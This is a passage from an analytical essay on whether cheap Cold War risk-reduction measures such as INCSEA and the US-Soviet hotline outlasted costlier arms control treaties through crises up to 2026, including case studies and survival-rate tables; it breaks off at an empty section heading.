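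Some accounts of the crisis are more favourable. Pedrozo writes that nearly 150 warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between the two navies, and gives INCSEA part of the credit. *Cold War at sea* says the agreement passed its first major test in the war. Avoiding collisions among so many ships was an achievement, but these verdicts hold only if aiming weapons and rehearsing attacks don't count as serious incidents. The CIA's *Outcomes of Hypothetical US-Soviet Naval Engagements During the 1973 Middle East Crisis* judged the balance of offensive naval weapons on 1 November to be very close. With the balance that close, neither fleet could safely ignore what looked like preparations for an attack.

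In the Jordanian crisis of 1970, before INCSEA, Soviet ships ran missiles onto their launchers in plain view of the Americans and tracked American aircraft with fire-control radars. The Sixth Fleet ordered escorts with rapid-fire guns to follow the Soviet ships so that the escorts could destroy most of the missiles before launch. In the 1973 crisis, the Soviets made similar threats despite INCSEA, but Murphy now had a rule to cite, and Moscow told its squadron to obey it. Soviet behaviour improved for at most a week as a result, so the 1973 crisis supports the sceptics more than INCSEA's admirers usually acknowledge.

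### How the annual review dealt with complaints

INCSEA's defenders have a stronger case when they point to what happened between crises. The first annual review opened in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the Americans, told his delegation not to boast or look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right.

The meeting started badly because the airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel replied, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast and spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. According to Winkler, the talks that followed were constructive and led to the 1973 protocol on merchant ships.

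Several features of the meetings made it easier to correct behaviour. Naval officers were talking to other naval officers who knew how close two ships could safely come. Each side had complaints, so each had a reason to answer the other's. According to Winkler's paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Soviets also kept sending many of the same people and were willing to admit fault when their ships had broken the rules. A delegate who had promised an improvement could expect to face the same Americans again.

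Three weeks after the 1983 review, Lehman gave examples of Soviet harassment that had stopped and American interceptions that had changed. These examples fit this account, and they are better evidence than the yearly totals because they connect a particular complaint to a change in conduct. Minutes of successive meetings would be better still because they would show how often a complaint came back.

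At least one issue, fixed minimum distances, did come back. The Soviets raised it again at later reviews, and the Americans never changed their position. The navies could use the review to get crews to follow the existing rules, but neither could use it to win a rule the other had already refused.

The review once helped with a dispute outside INCSEA's scope. After the Black Sea rammings of 1988, a Soviet admiral complained at that summer's meeting that the American voyages were unnecessarily provocative. McKinney reports that the American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and then recommended that the United States back off.

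### The meeting that Washington nearly postponed

In April 1980 the Americans had to decide whether the annual review was worth keeping. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan four months earlier, and the Americans were looking for ways to punish Moscow. Soviet ships and aircraft had since harassed the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea, and the US Navy had protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. The next review was due to begin in Moscow on 12 May.

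According to Winkler, the Pentagon's office for international security affairs had already considered postponing the meeting because of Afghanistan, or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. After two more incidents in late April, Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, also considered postponing it. On 29 April Vice Admiral Sylvester Foley recommended that the Pentagon approve a 90-day delay if Hayward wanted one.

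M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected to delaying the review for two reasons. The Soviets could claim that the Americans had breached the agreement, and the two sides would then have to renegotiate it. The Americans also needed the review because it was the place to seek redress for violations, and the Soviets had harassed their ship. The Pentagon did not approve the delay, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow discussing the Harlan County.

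Cifrino's first argument concerned R, the difficulty of rebuilding the agreement, and his second concerned B, the safety benefit of keeping it. Neither would have persuaded officials much if they had thought INCSEA worthless. Officials in the Navy and on the Pentagon's civilian staff did think of using the agreement as a protest, so it didn't survive only because nobody had the idea.

The Americans still protested by refusing to join in lavish social events outside Moscow, which annoyed their hosts. The Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

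Cutbacks in the hospitality and travel surrounding the talks continued under Reagan. In 1979 the visiting Soviets had met the Americans at the National War College and toured New York and Newport. In 1981 they met at a naval reserve centre and visited the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia. The following year Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger forbade the American delegation to travel overnight outside Moscow. The talks still took place every year and stayed cordial.

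Washington wanted the gesture but kept the meeting, which is hard to reconcile with the view that INCSEA was marginal, at least to the Americans. The episode is weaker evidence about Soviet conduct, because Winkler's account doesn't include the Soviets' answer about the Harlan County or any later change in the Barents Sea.

### The search for flight 007

The Soviets faced a similar test after they shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 on 1 September 1983. American and Japanese ships searched for the wreckage near Sakhalin, and the Soviet Navy tried to obstruct them. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, an American veteran of the annual reviews, called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement".

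The United States protested through the INCSEA channel. Foley, who had backed Hayward's option to delay the review in 1980, now commanded the Pacific Fleet and relied on the agreement himself. As he remembered it, the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out" if INCSEA meant anything, and the Soviets did.

The Soviets had strong reasons not to give way. The search was near their own coast, and the wreckage could embarrass them further. Reagan had publicly condemned the attack, and the two governments were barely cooperating on anything else. If the Soviet Navy had thought INCSEA unimportant, it could have ignored an American complaint and lost little more by doing so.

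Soviet divers secretly recovered the airliner's flight recorders that autumn, as Russia admitted in 1992. The obstruction may also have ended because the Soviet Navy had less reason to interfere once it had the recorders. Knowing when the harassment stopped would help to settle the question, but neither Foley's nor Kurth's account gives the date.

The recorders cannot explain why Kurth found the Soviets very conciliatory at the annual review in May 1984. They discussed their conduct in the Sea of Japan openly, and he thought they "did everything possible to preserve the agreement". In the same month, Moscow announced its boycott of the Los Angeles Olympics. The Soviet navy was working to repair a little-known agreement while its government was showing its anger in public.

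This is the best single case for INCSEA. The Soviets broke the rules, and the Americans used the agreement to complain. The obstruction then ended, and the Soviets tried to restore trust. But the story comes entirely from American officers who had worked with the agreement and were proud of it, and some of them were speaking years later. A Soviet record of the order to stop would make the evidence much stronger.

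### What the Soviet Navy gained from the meetings

Captain Edward Melanson, another veteran of the American delegation, gave a less flattering explanation for the Soviets' courtesy in 1984. He said the Americans saw INCSEA as a technical agreement, but the Soviet Navy valued it because it "set their service apart from the rest". No other branch of the Soviet armed forces dealt directly with its American counterpart.

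The Soviet Navy ranked low among the Soviet services, and Redden and Saunders point out that claiming rough equality with the US Navy would have helped it compete with the others for resources. When the first American delegation arrived in Moscow in 1971, its hosts drove it from the airport in limousines and promised that it would avoid the usual hindrances because the navy was running the visit. The officers' remark about Afghanistan also fits this motive, since they wanted the Americans to judge the navy separately from the government that had ordered the invasion.

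If Melanson is right, the Soviets' adherence to the agreement is weaker evidence that they thought it made war less likely. Winkler considered other motives besides prestige. All the evidence about the Soviets' motives comes from American observers or from what Soviet officers told them, so nobody can say how much each motive mattered.

The Soviet Navy valued the standing its special relationship with the Americans gave it, and it could keep that relationship only if they kept coming to the meetings, which they had nearly skipped in 1980. Its admirals therefore had a reason to restrain their captains, however likely they thought an accidental war was. If that meant fewer Soviet ships blocked a search or aimed at a carrier, it made the sea safer whatever the admirals' motive.

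Prestige also cannot explain why the US Navy kept the agreement. The Americans gained no standing by meeting a weaker rival, and Cifrino argued for going to Moscow on the grounds that the US Navy needed somewhere to complain. The two navies seem to have kept the agreement for partly different reasons, and the Soviet reason, a wish to be treated as the US Navy's equal, was less dependable in a crisis. In October 1973, Volobuyev's ships still rehearsed attacks on American carriers.

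## Counting the measures that failed as well as those that lasted

People still write about the hotline and INCSEA largely because both lasted, so they are a poor sample for working out why measures last. Both were cheap, but that explains very little about their survival if most of the measures that failed were cheap too. Drawing lessons only from the cases that lasted is survivorship bias. To avoid it, we need the rest of the US–Soviet record, including measures that failed, proposals that governments never agreed to, and agreements that hardly anyone cites.

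### Why successes alone cannot explain success

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) describes how scholars trying to explain why a few developing countries had grown so fast often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers, and many of the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They had not checked whether slow-growing countries repressed labour just as much.

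Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1, for free unions and legal strikes, to 4, for unions that were illegal or wholly under government control. She then compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth among East Asian countries. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 per cent, and the more repressive countries grew very slightly more slowly.

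Specialists chose to study East Asia because they knew the region, not because it was growing fast, but the result was still misleading. Writers on risk reduction also tend to choose the measures they know, and those are mostly the ones still working. Witherspoon and colleagues, for instance, take unofficial dialogues, hotlines and nuclear risk reduction centres as their Cold War cases. Studying such cases is a sensible way to look for designs to copy, but it cannot show which features made the measures last.

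*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on case studies, argues that researchers should worry about selection bias even if they don't want to generalise. The problem therefore affects a historian who only wants to explain INCSEA. Some evidence is unaffected. We would learn just as much from Cifrino's reasons for holding the annual review in 1980 if every other agreement had collapsed. But we cannot learn from them whether a more expensive agreement would have been in greater danger.

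### Ten agreements, five crises and three abandoned talks

The table covers the main security agreements the two governments negotiated from 1963 to 1979, and three sets of talks that produced nothing. It leaves out treaties such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose fate depended on many other countries. "High" cost means a measure limited weapons or tests that at least one side might otherwise have wanted. The crises are those of 1967, 1973, 1979, 1981 and 1983.

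| Measure | Cost | What it constrained | Crises met | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Low | Nothing | All five | In force; both sides used and upgraded it |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | High | Nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space | All five | In force; both sides tested underground instead |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Low | Silence about nuclear accidents and some missile launches | 1973–83 | In force; no clear use in a crisis |
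| INCSEA, 1972 | Low | Harassment at sea | 1973–83 | In force; breaches, complaints and some corrections |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | High | Missile defences | 1973–83 | In force until the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Interim Agreement (SALT I), 1972 | High | Number of missile launchers | 1973–83 | Expired in 1977; both sides went on observing it until 1986 |
| Basic Principles, 1972 | Low | Seeking advantage at the other's expense | 1973–83 | Never cancelled; little effect |
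| Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | Low | Threats of force; failure to consult | 1973–83 | In force; little effect |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | High | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | 1979–83 | Unratified until 1990; both sides said they would observe it |
| SALT II, 1979 | High | Long-range missiles and bombers | 1979–83 | Never ratified; Washington dropped the limits in 1986 |
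| Indian Ocean talks, 1977–78 | High | Naval forces in the region | None of the five | Washington broke them off |
| Anti-satellite talks, 1978–79 | High | Weapons against satellites | 1979 | Never resumed |
| Comprehensive test ban talks, 1977–80 | High | All nuclear tests | 1979 | Lapsed; Reagan declined to resume them |

Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists several more measures from the end of the Cold War, including the risk reduction centres of 1987 and an agreement on dangerous military activities of 1989. They came after all five crises, so they cannot be counted here as having either failed or lasted.

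### Two promises of good behaviour

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations on 29 May 1972, four days after INCSEA. They promised to avoid military confrontations, to show restraint and not to seek advantage at each other's expense. The document created no meeting, no office and no way to decide whether either side had broken it.

In October 1973 the Soviet leadership knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack Israel and evacuated Soviet families from both countries, but it did not warn Washington. Kissinger used the war to reduce Soviet influence in Egypt. The Basic Principles do not seem to have led either government to give up anything it wanted.

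In June 1973 Brezhnev and Nixon signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. They promised not to threaten each other with force and, as Russia Matters summarises it, to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if relations ever involved a risk of nuclear conflict. Four months later, on the night of 24 October, Brezhnev threatened to send troops to Egypt. Nixon's advisers put American forces on worldwide alert several hours before they answered him. The reply warned that unilateral Soviet action would violate both the 1972 principles and the 1973 agreement.

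The agreement seems to have added little beyond a phrase for Washington to use in its protest. A defender could call this exchange of letters the urgent consultation that the agreement required, but Johnson and Kosygin had consulted urgently in 1967 without any such promise.

The 1973 agreement did almost nothing in the crisis it was written for, yet Russia Matters describes it as still in force and "of unlimited duration". INCSEA's legal survival by itself therefore deserves hardly any weight.

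These two cases also weaken the argument that INCSEA was valuable because it was never suspended. If cancelling a worthless measure is a convenient way to protest, Carter or Reagan should have renounced the Basic Principles, but neither did. Perhaps cancelling a promise to avoid nuclear war looks worse than ignoring it. Governments may also forget a document that requires nothing of them.

INCSEA was easier to use as a gesture, though, because officials could postpone its yearly meeting. American officials considered doing so in 1980 but went ahead with the meeting. They did drop some other cheap cooperation. After Poland imposed martial law, Reagan let a space cooperation agreement expire in 1982. Nixon had signed it the day before INCSEA was signed.

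The wording of the two agreements may partly explain why INCSEA lasted and the space agreement did not. INCSEA renewed automatically every three years unless one side gave notice, while the space agreement ended unless both sides extended it. Reagan could let the space agreement lapse by doing nothing, but he would have had to decide to end INCSEA.

### Whether anyone used the accidents agreement

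The Accidents Measures Agreement looks more practical than the two declarations. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a special working group at the arms talks produced both it and the 1971 agreement to modernise the hotline. Each government must warn the other about unexplained incidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, unidentified objects on its warning systems if they create a risk of nuclear war, and missile launches beyond its own territory towards the other country.

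The 1971 agreement was meant for news like the loss of the Soviet submarine K-219, which is the best candidate for a recorded use of it. The submarine carried 16 ballistic missiles, and an explosion in a missile tube crippled it near Bermuda on 3 October 1986. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told Reagan about the fire two hours before the Soviet news agency announced it. His message assured Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch.

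But the National Security Archive (2016), which published the Soviet leadership's discussion of the accident, attributes Gorbachev's openness to the serious damage his government had suffered from its secrecy about the Chernobyl reactor disaster that April, and to his upcoming meeting with Reagan in Iceland. Reagan (1986) also made the Chernobyl connection at the time, writing in *Diary Entry*, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The Archive's account does not mention the 1971 agreement. The message fits the agreement's terms, but nothing here shows that Gorbachev sent it because of them.

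Two false alarms count against the agreement. In November 1979 a training scenario on an American warning computer looked like a mass Soviet missile attack, and Brezhnev later wrote to Carter to complain about it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles in flight, and Moscow kept the incident secret for years. Each government could say that it had no duty to report because its officers had caught the error before any risk of war arose. The agreement's condition gives a government an excuse to stay silent in many of the cases where the other side would most like an explanation.

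The duty to announce missile launches lasted longer. Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009) explains that the early agreements covered only some launches. In 1988 the two governments extended the duty to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with at least 24 hours' notice. They would have had little reason to do this if they thought such notices were useless. The 1971 agreement was probably of some use in ordinary years, even though it did not clearly help in any crisis.

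### Costly limits that outlasted the same crises

If governments keep only measures that require little sacrifice, they should have dropped the limits on weapons first. Both governments continued to observe most of the limits in SALT II, the usual example of a measure that failed, after Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the treaty following the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1985 Reagan ordered the Navy to dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over a ceiling. He announced in May 1986 that he would no longer be bound by the limits, and American forces exceeded one that November. By then the treaty would have expired even if it had been ratified, and its limits had lasted through the crises over Afghanistan and Poland and the shooting down of flight 007.

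The Limited Test Ban Treaty and the ABM Treaty remained in full legal force through the same crises. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, explains such patience by arguing that Washington is so anxious to protect the process that it keeps to an agreement long after the other side has stopped, which can prolong the agreement. American conduct over the radar partly fits this explanation. But Reagan's government publicly accused Moscow of violations and abandoned the SALT II limits, so reluctance to confront them cannot be the whole reason that demanding treaties lasted.

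A sceptic can also question how much the two countries gave up in these treaties. The test ban let both go on testing underground. In 1975 the United States finished the one missile defence site it was building under the ABM Treaty, then closed it within months because Congress thought it a waste of money. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that Nixon's government pursued the ABM Treaty for several reasons, including military advantage as well as stability. Gray adds that a country with 12,000 to 13,000 strategic warheads, as the United States had in 1989, could withstand many mistakes in arms control.

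Even allowing for these points, the treaties required greater concessions than a teleprinter did. The ABM Treaty stopped both governments from building nationwide missile defences, which some American officials badly wanted by the 1980s. If the sceptic counts even that as cheap, nearly every arms agreement is cheap, and no lasting agreement could disprove the claim that only cheap ones last.

### Survival rates and how easily they move

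Whether a measure survived depends on what counts as survival. A measure passes the legal test here if it stayed in force through every crisis that occurred before it expired. It passes the conduct test if both governments broadly kept to it, or made real use of it, during those crises. INCSEA passes the conduct test despite the breaches of October 1973, because the navies used it to complain and sometimes changed their behavior. The Accidents Measures Agreement and the two declarations fail the conduct test.

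| Cases and coding | Cheap measures that survived | Costly measures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Famous cases: hotline and INCSEA against SALT II, which fails because the Senate never approved it | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| All ten agreements, legal test | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| All ten agreements, conduct test | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Conduct test, without the two declarations | 2 of 3 (67%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
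| Conduct test, with the Limited Test Ban Treaty and SALT I counted as cheap | 4 of 7 (57%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Conduct test, with the ABM Treaty failing because of the radar and SALT II because Washington dropped it in 1986 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Conduct test, with both of those failing, no declarations, and the accidents agreement passing | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The famous cases suggest that cheap measures survive and costly ones do not. Across all ten agreements, cheap measures still do better on the legal test, but only because it counts a forgotten promise from 1973 as a success and SALT II as a failure. Costly measures do better on the conduct test. Cheap measures come out clearly ahead again only if several debatable changes are made at once.

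None of these percentages is reliable. If cost had nothing to do with survival and three of the ten agreements failed at random, all three would fall in the same group of five one time in six, so even the widest gap on the conduct test could easily be due to chance. The results also depend on the starting date. A list that began in 1958 would include the informal pause in nuclear testing, a costly measure that the Soviet Union ended in 1961 during the Berlin crisis, and the costly group would no longer have a perfect record.

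Counting the agreements separately also overstates how independent they were. The two governments signed INCSEA, the ABM Treaty, SALT I and the Basic Principles within a week, and all four faced the same crises.

Even the list of crises includes only well-known cases. Leitenberg (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History*, argues that governments threatened or considered using nuclear weapons far more often than the famous crises suggest. Some agreements may therefore have survived or failed during crises that are missing from the table.

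The ten cases show that being cheap did not guarantee that governments would follow a measure. The Basic Principles cost almost nothing and changed very little. Measures did not have to be cheap to last, either, since the ABM Treaty was not cheap and lasted through the same years. Unlike the declarations, the hotline and INCSEA gave officials something to use when a crisis came. The hotline gave leaders a working machine, and INCSEA gave navies specific rules and a yearly meeting.

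### The proposals that never became agreements

Counting the three abandoned talks would lower the costly group's record on the conduct test from five out of five to five out of eight. Counting advance notice of naval exercises, which the US Navy refused in the late 1980s, would lower the cheap group's to two out of six. But there is no clear rule for which failed proposals to include. If each of the nearly two dozen Soviet naval proposals counted separately, the costly group would look far worse. Rejected proposals are better evidence of which measures governments will sign than of which signed measures last.

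*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers an explanation for why rivals agree on so few weapons limits, even though limits would save both sides money. Each side fears the other will cheat, but inspectors with enough access to find a hidden missile can also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that it leaves the inspected country vulnerable to attack.

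Invented numbers show how their model works. Suppose a government that arms in secret has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, that success would be worth 40 to it, and that the attempt costs 1. Its expected gain from cheating is 3. Suppose the agreement is worth at most 10 to the government, which loses it if the arming succeeds or monitors detect the attempt. The chance of losing the agreement must then be at least 30 per cent to deter cheating. Success accounts for 10 percentage points of that, so monitors need to catch at least 22 per cent of the attempts that have not yet succeeded.

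If satellites and spies can reach 22 per cent on their own, the two sides need no inspectors. If they can reach only 15 per cent, the agreement depends on inspections, and the governments will not sign it if inspections good enough to reach 22 per cent would reveal too many military secrets.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile forces failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count launchers. Their online appendix also describes why the test ban left out underground explosions. Both sides accepted inspections of suspicious tremors in principle, but the Americans wanted more inspections than the Soviets would allow, so the treaty covered only the tests that each country could detect from outside the other's territory.

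The hotline and INCSEA are both easy to check. Operators test the line every day, and a captain can see whether another ship is crossing his bow. The ABM Treaty was also easy to check, because missile defences needed large radars that satellites could photograph, as they did the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Ease of checking may therefore explain which agreements were reached at all better than cheapness does.

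Coe and Vaynman expect agreement to be hard when civilian and military equipment look alike. The anti-satellite talks fit their theory fairly well, because Soviet negotiators argued that the American space shuttle could serve as a weapon against satellites. The theory is a poor fit for the Indian Ocean talks, since warships are easy to count. Washington broke those talks off in early 1978 over Soviet and Cuban intervention in the war between Ethiopia and Somalia. Some proposals failed because of politics, even though neither side would have had to reveal much.

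The filter also limits what we can learn from the costly treaties that lasted. A government will normally sign a measure only if it expects the benefit to exceed the cost. Suppose possible benefits run from 1 to 10, a cheap measure costs 1 and a costly one costs 7. Governments would sign cheap measures with benefits of 2 to 10, averaging 6, but costly ones only with benefits of 8, 9 or 10. The costly agreements that exist would therefore be unusually valuable, and their survival would be weak evidence of how an average costly proposal would have fared if someone had pushed the two governments into signing it.

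von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found strong evidence of such a filter in a different field. Members of the International Monetary Fund can promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions, and countries that have promised restrict payments much less often. But von Stein found that they had mostly changed before they signed. The share imposing restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the last four years before signing. After allowing for the unmeasured reasons that led countries to sign, von Stein concluded that the promise itself had little effect.

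If sick people choose to take a drug and healthy people do not, comparing their health afterwards does not show whether the drug works. Cold War risk-reduction measures present the same problem because the two superpowers chose whether to adopt them. Incidents at sea fell in 1968 and 1969, which suggests that both navies could restrain themselves without an agreement when they wanted to.

Simmons and Hopkins reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can attract countries that are already willing to comply and still constrain them afterwards. A navy might sign INCSEA because it already wanted fewer collisions, and later obey the rules when it would rather not. von Stein could compare countries that had signed with countries that had not, using a sample of up to 133. There were only two superpowers, so INCSEA has no such comparison group. Evidence that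 it constrained anyone has to come from episodes such as the search for flight 007, when the Soviet Navy had good reason not to give way.

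## Checking the answer against the crises since 2014

In early 2014 Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine, and in February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. By the end of 2022 relations between Washington and Moscow were at their lowest point since the Cold War. The claim that measures requiring little of governments outlast more demanding ones was based on earlier crises, so the crises of 2014 and 2022 are a new test of it. If measures survive because they require little, the demanding agreements should have ended and the others should have survived.

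### The treaties that ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles to comply with it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States stayed in the treaty for another five years before withdrawing in August 2019.

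The Treaty on Open Skies is harder to classify. It limited no weapons, but it required each of its more than 30 members to let the others fly unarmed aircraft over its territory and photograph its military sites. In 2018 Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, still cited the treaty as a success that a revised INCSEA could build on. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted some flights, and Russia left in December 2021.

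New START, which took effect in 2011, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Russia suspended it in February 2023. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026) blamed the suspension on American hostility and missile defences, but noted that Russia had promised to stay within the treaty's central limits until they expired, and that the United States had done the same.

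Russia stopped giving the United States half-yearly data on its nuclear forces and the treaty's advance notices of tests and deployments. Westmeath Examiner's *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* describes this as another Kremlin attempt to discourage Western support for Ukraine. Russia kept the limits on its weapons, although sharing information was much less of a burden. If governments always dropped the most burdensome commitments first, Russia would have dropped the limits and kept sharing information. Secrecy may have mattered more to Russia during a war, but withholding the data was also a good way to protest because Washington wanted them.

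New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so it would have ended that day even if relations had been good. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits informally for another year. President Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but Washington never formally replied. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the Americans did. Without inspections or exchanges of data, each side must rely mainly on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

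### Notices of missile launches

When Russia stopped sending notices under New START in 2023, it promised to keep sending those that the 1988 launch agreement required. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, would not say whether the older agreement covered every test Russia had been announcing.

The 1988 agreement also outlasted New START, at least for a time. On 3 March 2026 the US Air Force launched an unarmed Minuteman III missile from California, and C4 Defence (2026) reports that Ryabkov confirmed Washington had given notice. In B92's *Moscow admits* (2026), he says the agreement "is working".

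Russia's decision in 2023 to keep sending one set of notices is the best evidence for the defenders since 2014. The Russian government was looking for ways to put pressure on Washington and had just cut off another set. Ending both would have saved a little work and made a stronger protest.

Unusually, a launch notice protects the country that sends it. If Russia tests a missile without warning, the main danger is that American officers will mistake the test for an attack and respond. Neither government can withhold its notices to punish the other without also putting itself at risk, so each has a reason to keep sending them, just as drivers have a reason to keep to the correct side of the road.

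Ryabkov was answering a question about an American test, so his statement does not establish that Russia announces all of its own launches. The statement also dates from March, and *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US* (Aris, 2026) reports that in May he said talks with the United States on strategic stability were "closed". Whether the notices have continued since then is unknown.

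### The naval reviews

INCSEA's record was more uneven. The two navies met in November 2013 and not again until June 2015, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* (2015).

| Year | Annual review |
|---|---|
| 2014 | None |
| 2015 | Naples, 10 June |
| 2016 | Moscow, 8 June |
| 2017 | Newport, 25 July |
| 2018 | Moscow, 25 July |
| 2019 | Washington, 18 July |
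| 2020 | None |
| 2021 | Moscow, 25 May |
| 2022–2026 | Unknown |

The dates come from American military notices. U.S. Navy (2015) covers the Naples meeting, and U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) covers the next two. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018), *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) and *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) cover the rest. The 2021 notice attributes the gap in 2020 to the COVID-19 pandemic.

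We can't infer from the pandemic how much either navy valued the meeting, but the gap in 2014 is awkward for the defenders because the navies did not hold the review in the year of the worst crisis since the Cold War, when they had most to discuss. By November of that year, the European Leadership Network had listed almost 40 potentially dangerous incidents between Russian and Western forces.

Such a gap had a Cold War precedent. American officials decided against delaying the review in 1980. But Winkler notes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger moved the May 1985 meeting to November after Arthur Nicholson, an American officer, was killed in East Germany. The meeting still took place that year, but the episode weakens the case that Washington thought the review too useful to delay in protest.

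The meetings from 2015 to 2019 are better evidence for the defenders. After the seizure of Crimea, Congress barred military cooperation with Russia, and the US Navy stopped communicating regularly with its Russian counterpart. The Navy still held the INCSEA review, as Copp (2016) reports. European Leadership Network's *The US-Russia military hotline in Europe* (2022) explains that Congress later used the defence act for 2019 to exempt talks meant to reduce the risk of conflict from the limit on cooperation.

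The June 2016 review is also a test of whether INCSEA survived only because the public had never heard of it. That April, Russian Su-24 attack aircraft repeatedly flew past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, once coming within about 30 feet by an American official's estimate. The U.S. Navy released photographs, which newspapers around the world printed. The two navies still met in Moscow eight weeks later, although an angry public might have welcomed a cancellation.

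It is much less clear that the meeting did any good. Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, said that the Americans had used it to tell the Russians that such flying was "just not helpful". But by the time Richardson spoke in late July, American warships had had two more close encounters with the Russians in the Mediterranean within a month. Russian aircraft made dangerous passes in 2017 as well. In 1983, by contrast, Soviet ships stopped obstructing a search after an American complaint. The reviews may have corrected smaller problems that outsiders don't know about, because the two navies keep the details private.

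That privacy may matter more than it seems. Winkler writes that the Pentagon once had a rubber stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers about incidents. At one review in the 1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a Soviet pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him. An admiral would find that harder today, when a navy often learns of a complaint from a video of the incident that the other side has posted.

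INCSEA is probably still in force, since it renews automatically and in December 2023 Winkler described it as still in place. It is unknown whether the navies have met since May 2021. If they have not, INCSEA has gone five years without the reviews that are its main way of correcting misconduct.

Moscow still says it wants agreements of this kind. Карташов (2026) reports in *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море* that in October 2026 the Russian embassy in Copenhagen complained that Denmark had refused to discuss one. According to the embassy, a Danish helicopter had come within 10 metres of a Russian warship in June, and in September a Russian corvette had fired two flares towards another Danish helicopter. The embassy also said that Russia already had similar agreements in force with many NATO countries. This is only the Russian account, and the offer let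 Moscow present itself as the reasonable side. Denmark may have thought that signing anything with Russia during the war would hurt it politically, in which case the agreement was not cheap for Denmark.

### Whether the hotline still works

The official statements about the hotline contradict each other. All of them come from the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, through the state news agency TASS.

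In February 2023 Peskov told TASS that the hotline was still functioning, although Putin and President Joe Biden had not used it. In November 2024, according to TASS, Peskov answered "No" when asked whether it was still active. He said the presidents now had a special protected channel with video, which nobody had used lately. TASS's *Hotline between Moscow and Washington remains in place*, evidently from March 2025, quotes Peskov as saying that a hotline between the presidents had long existed and that Biden's government had hardly used it.

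Peskov may have meant in 2024 that a newer system had replaced the old equipment, and then called the new system "the hotline" in 2025. Politics could also explain the change in his statements, since Trump had taken office in between and Moscow wanted better relations. A secure link of some kind probably exists, but it is unclear whether it directly succeeded the 1963 hotline or whether it still works in late 2026.

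Neither leader seems to have needed the hotline. As of November 2024, the Kremlin's website listed the last call between Putin and an American president as taking place on 12 February 2022, twelve days before the invasion. The two men therefore went more than two and a half years of war in Europe without speaking directly by any means. This is only weak evidence against the hotline, although American officials did worry about escalation during those years and sent their warnings through other people.

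### The channel that Washington suspended

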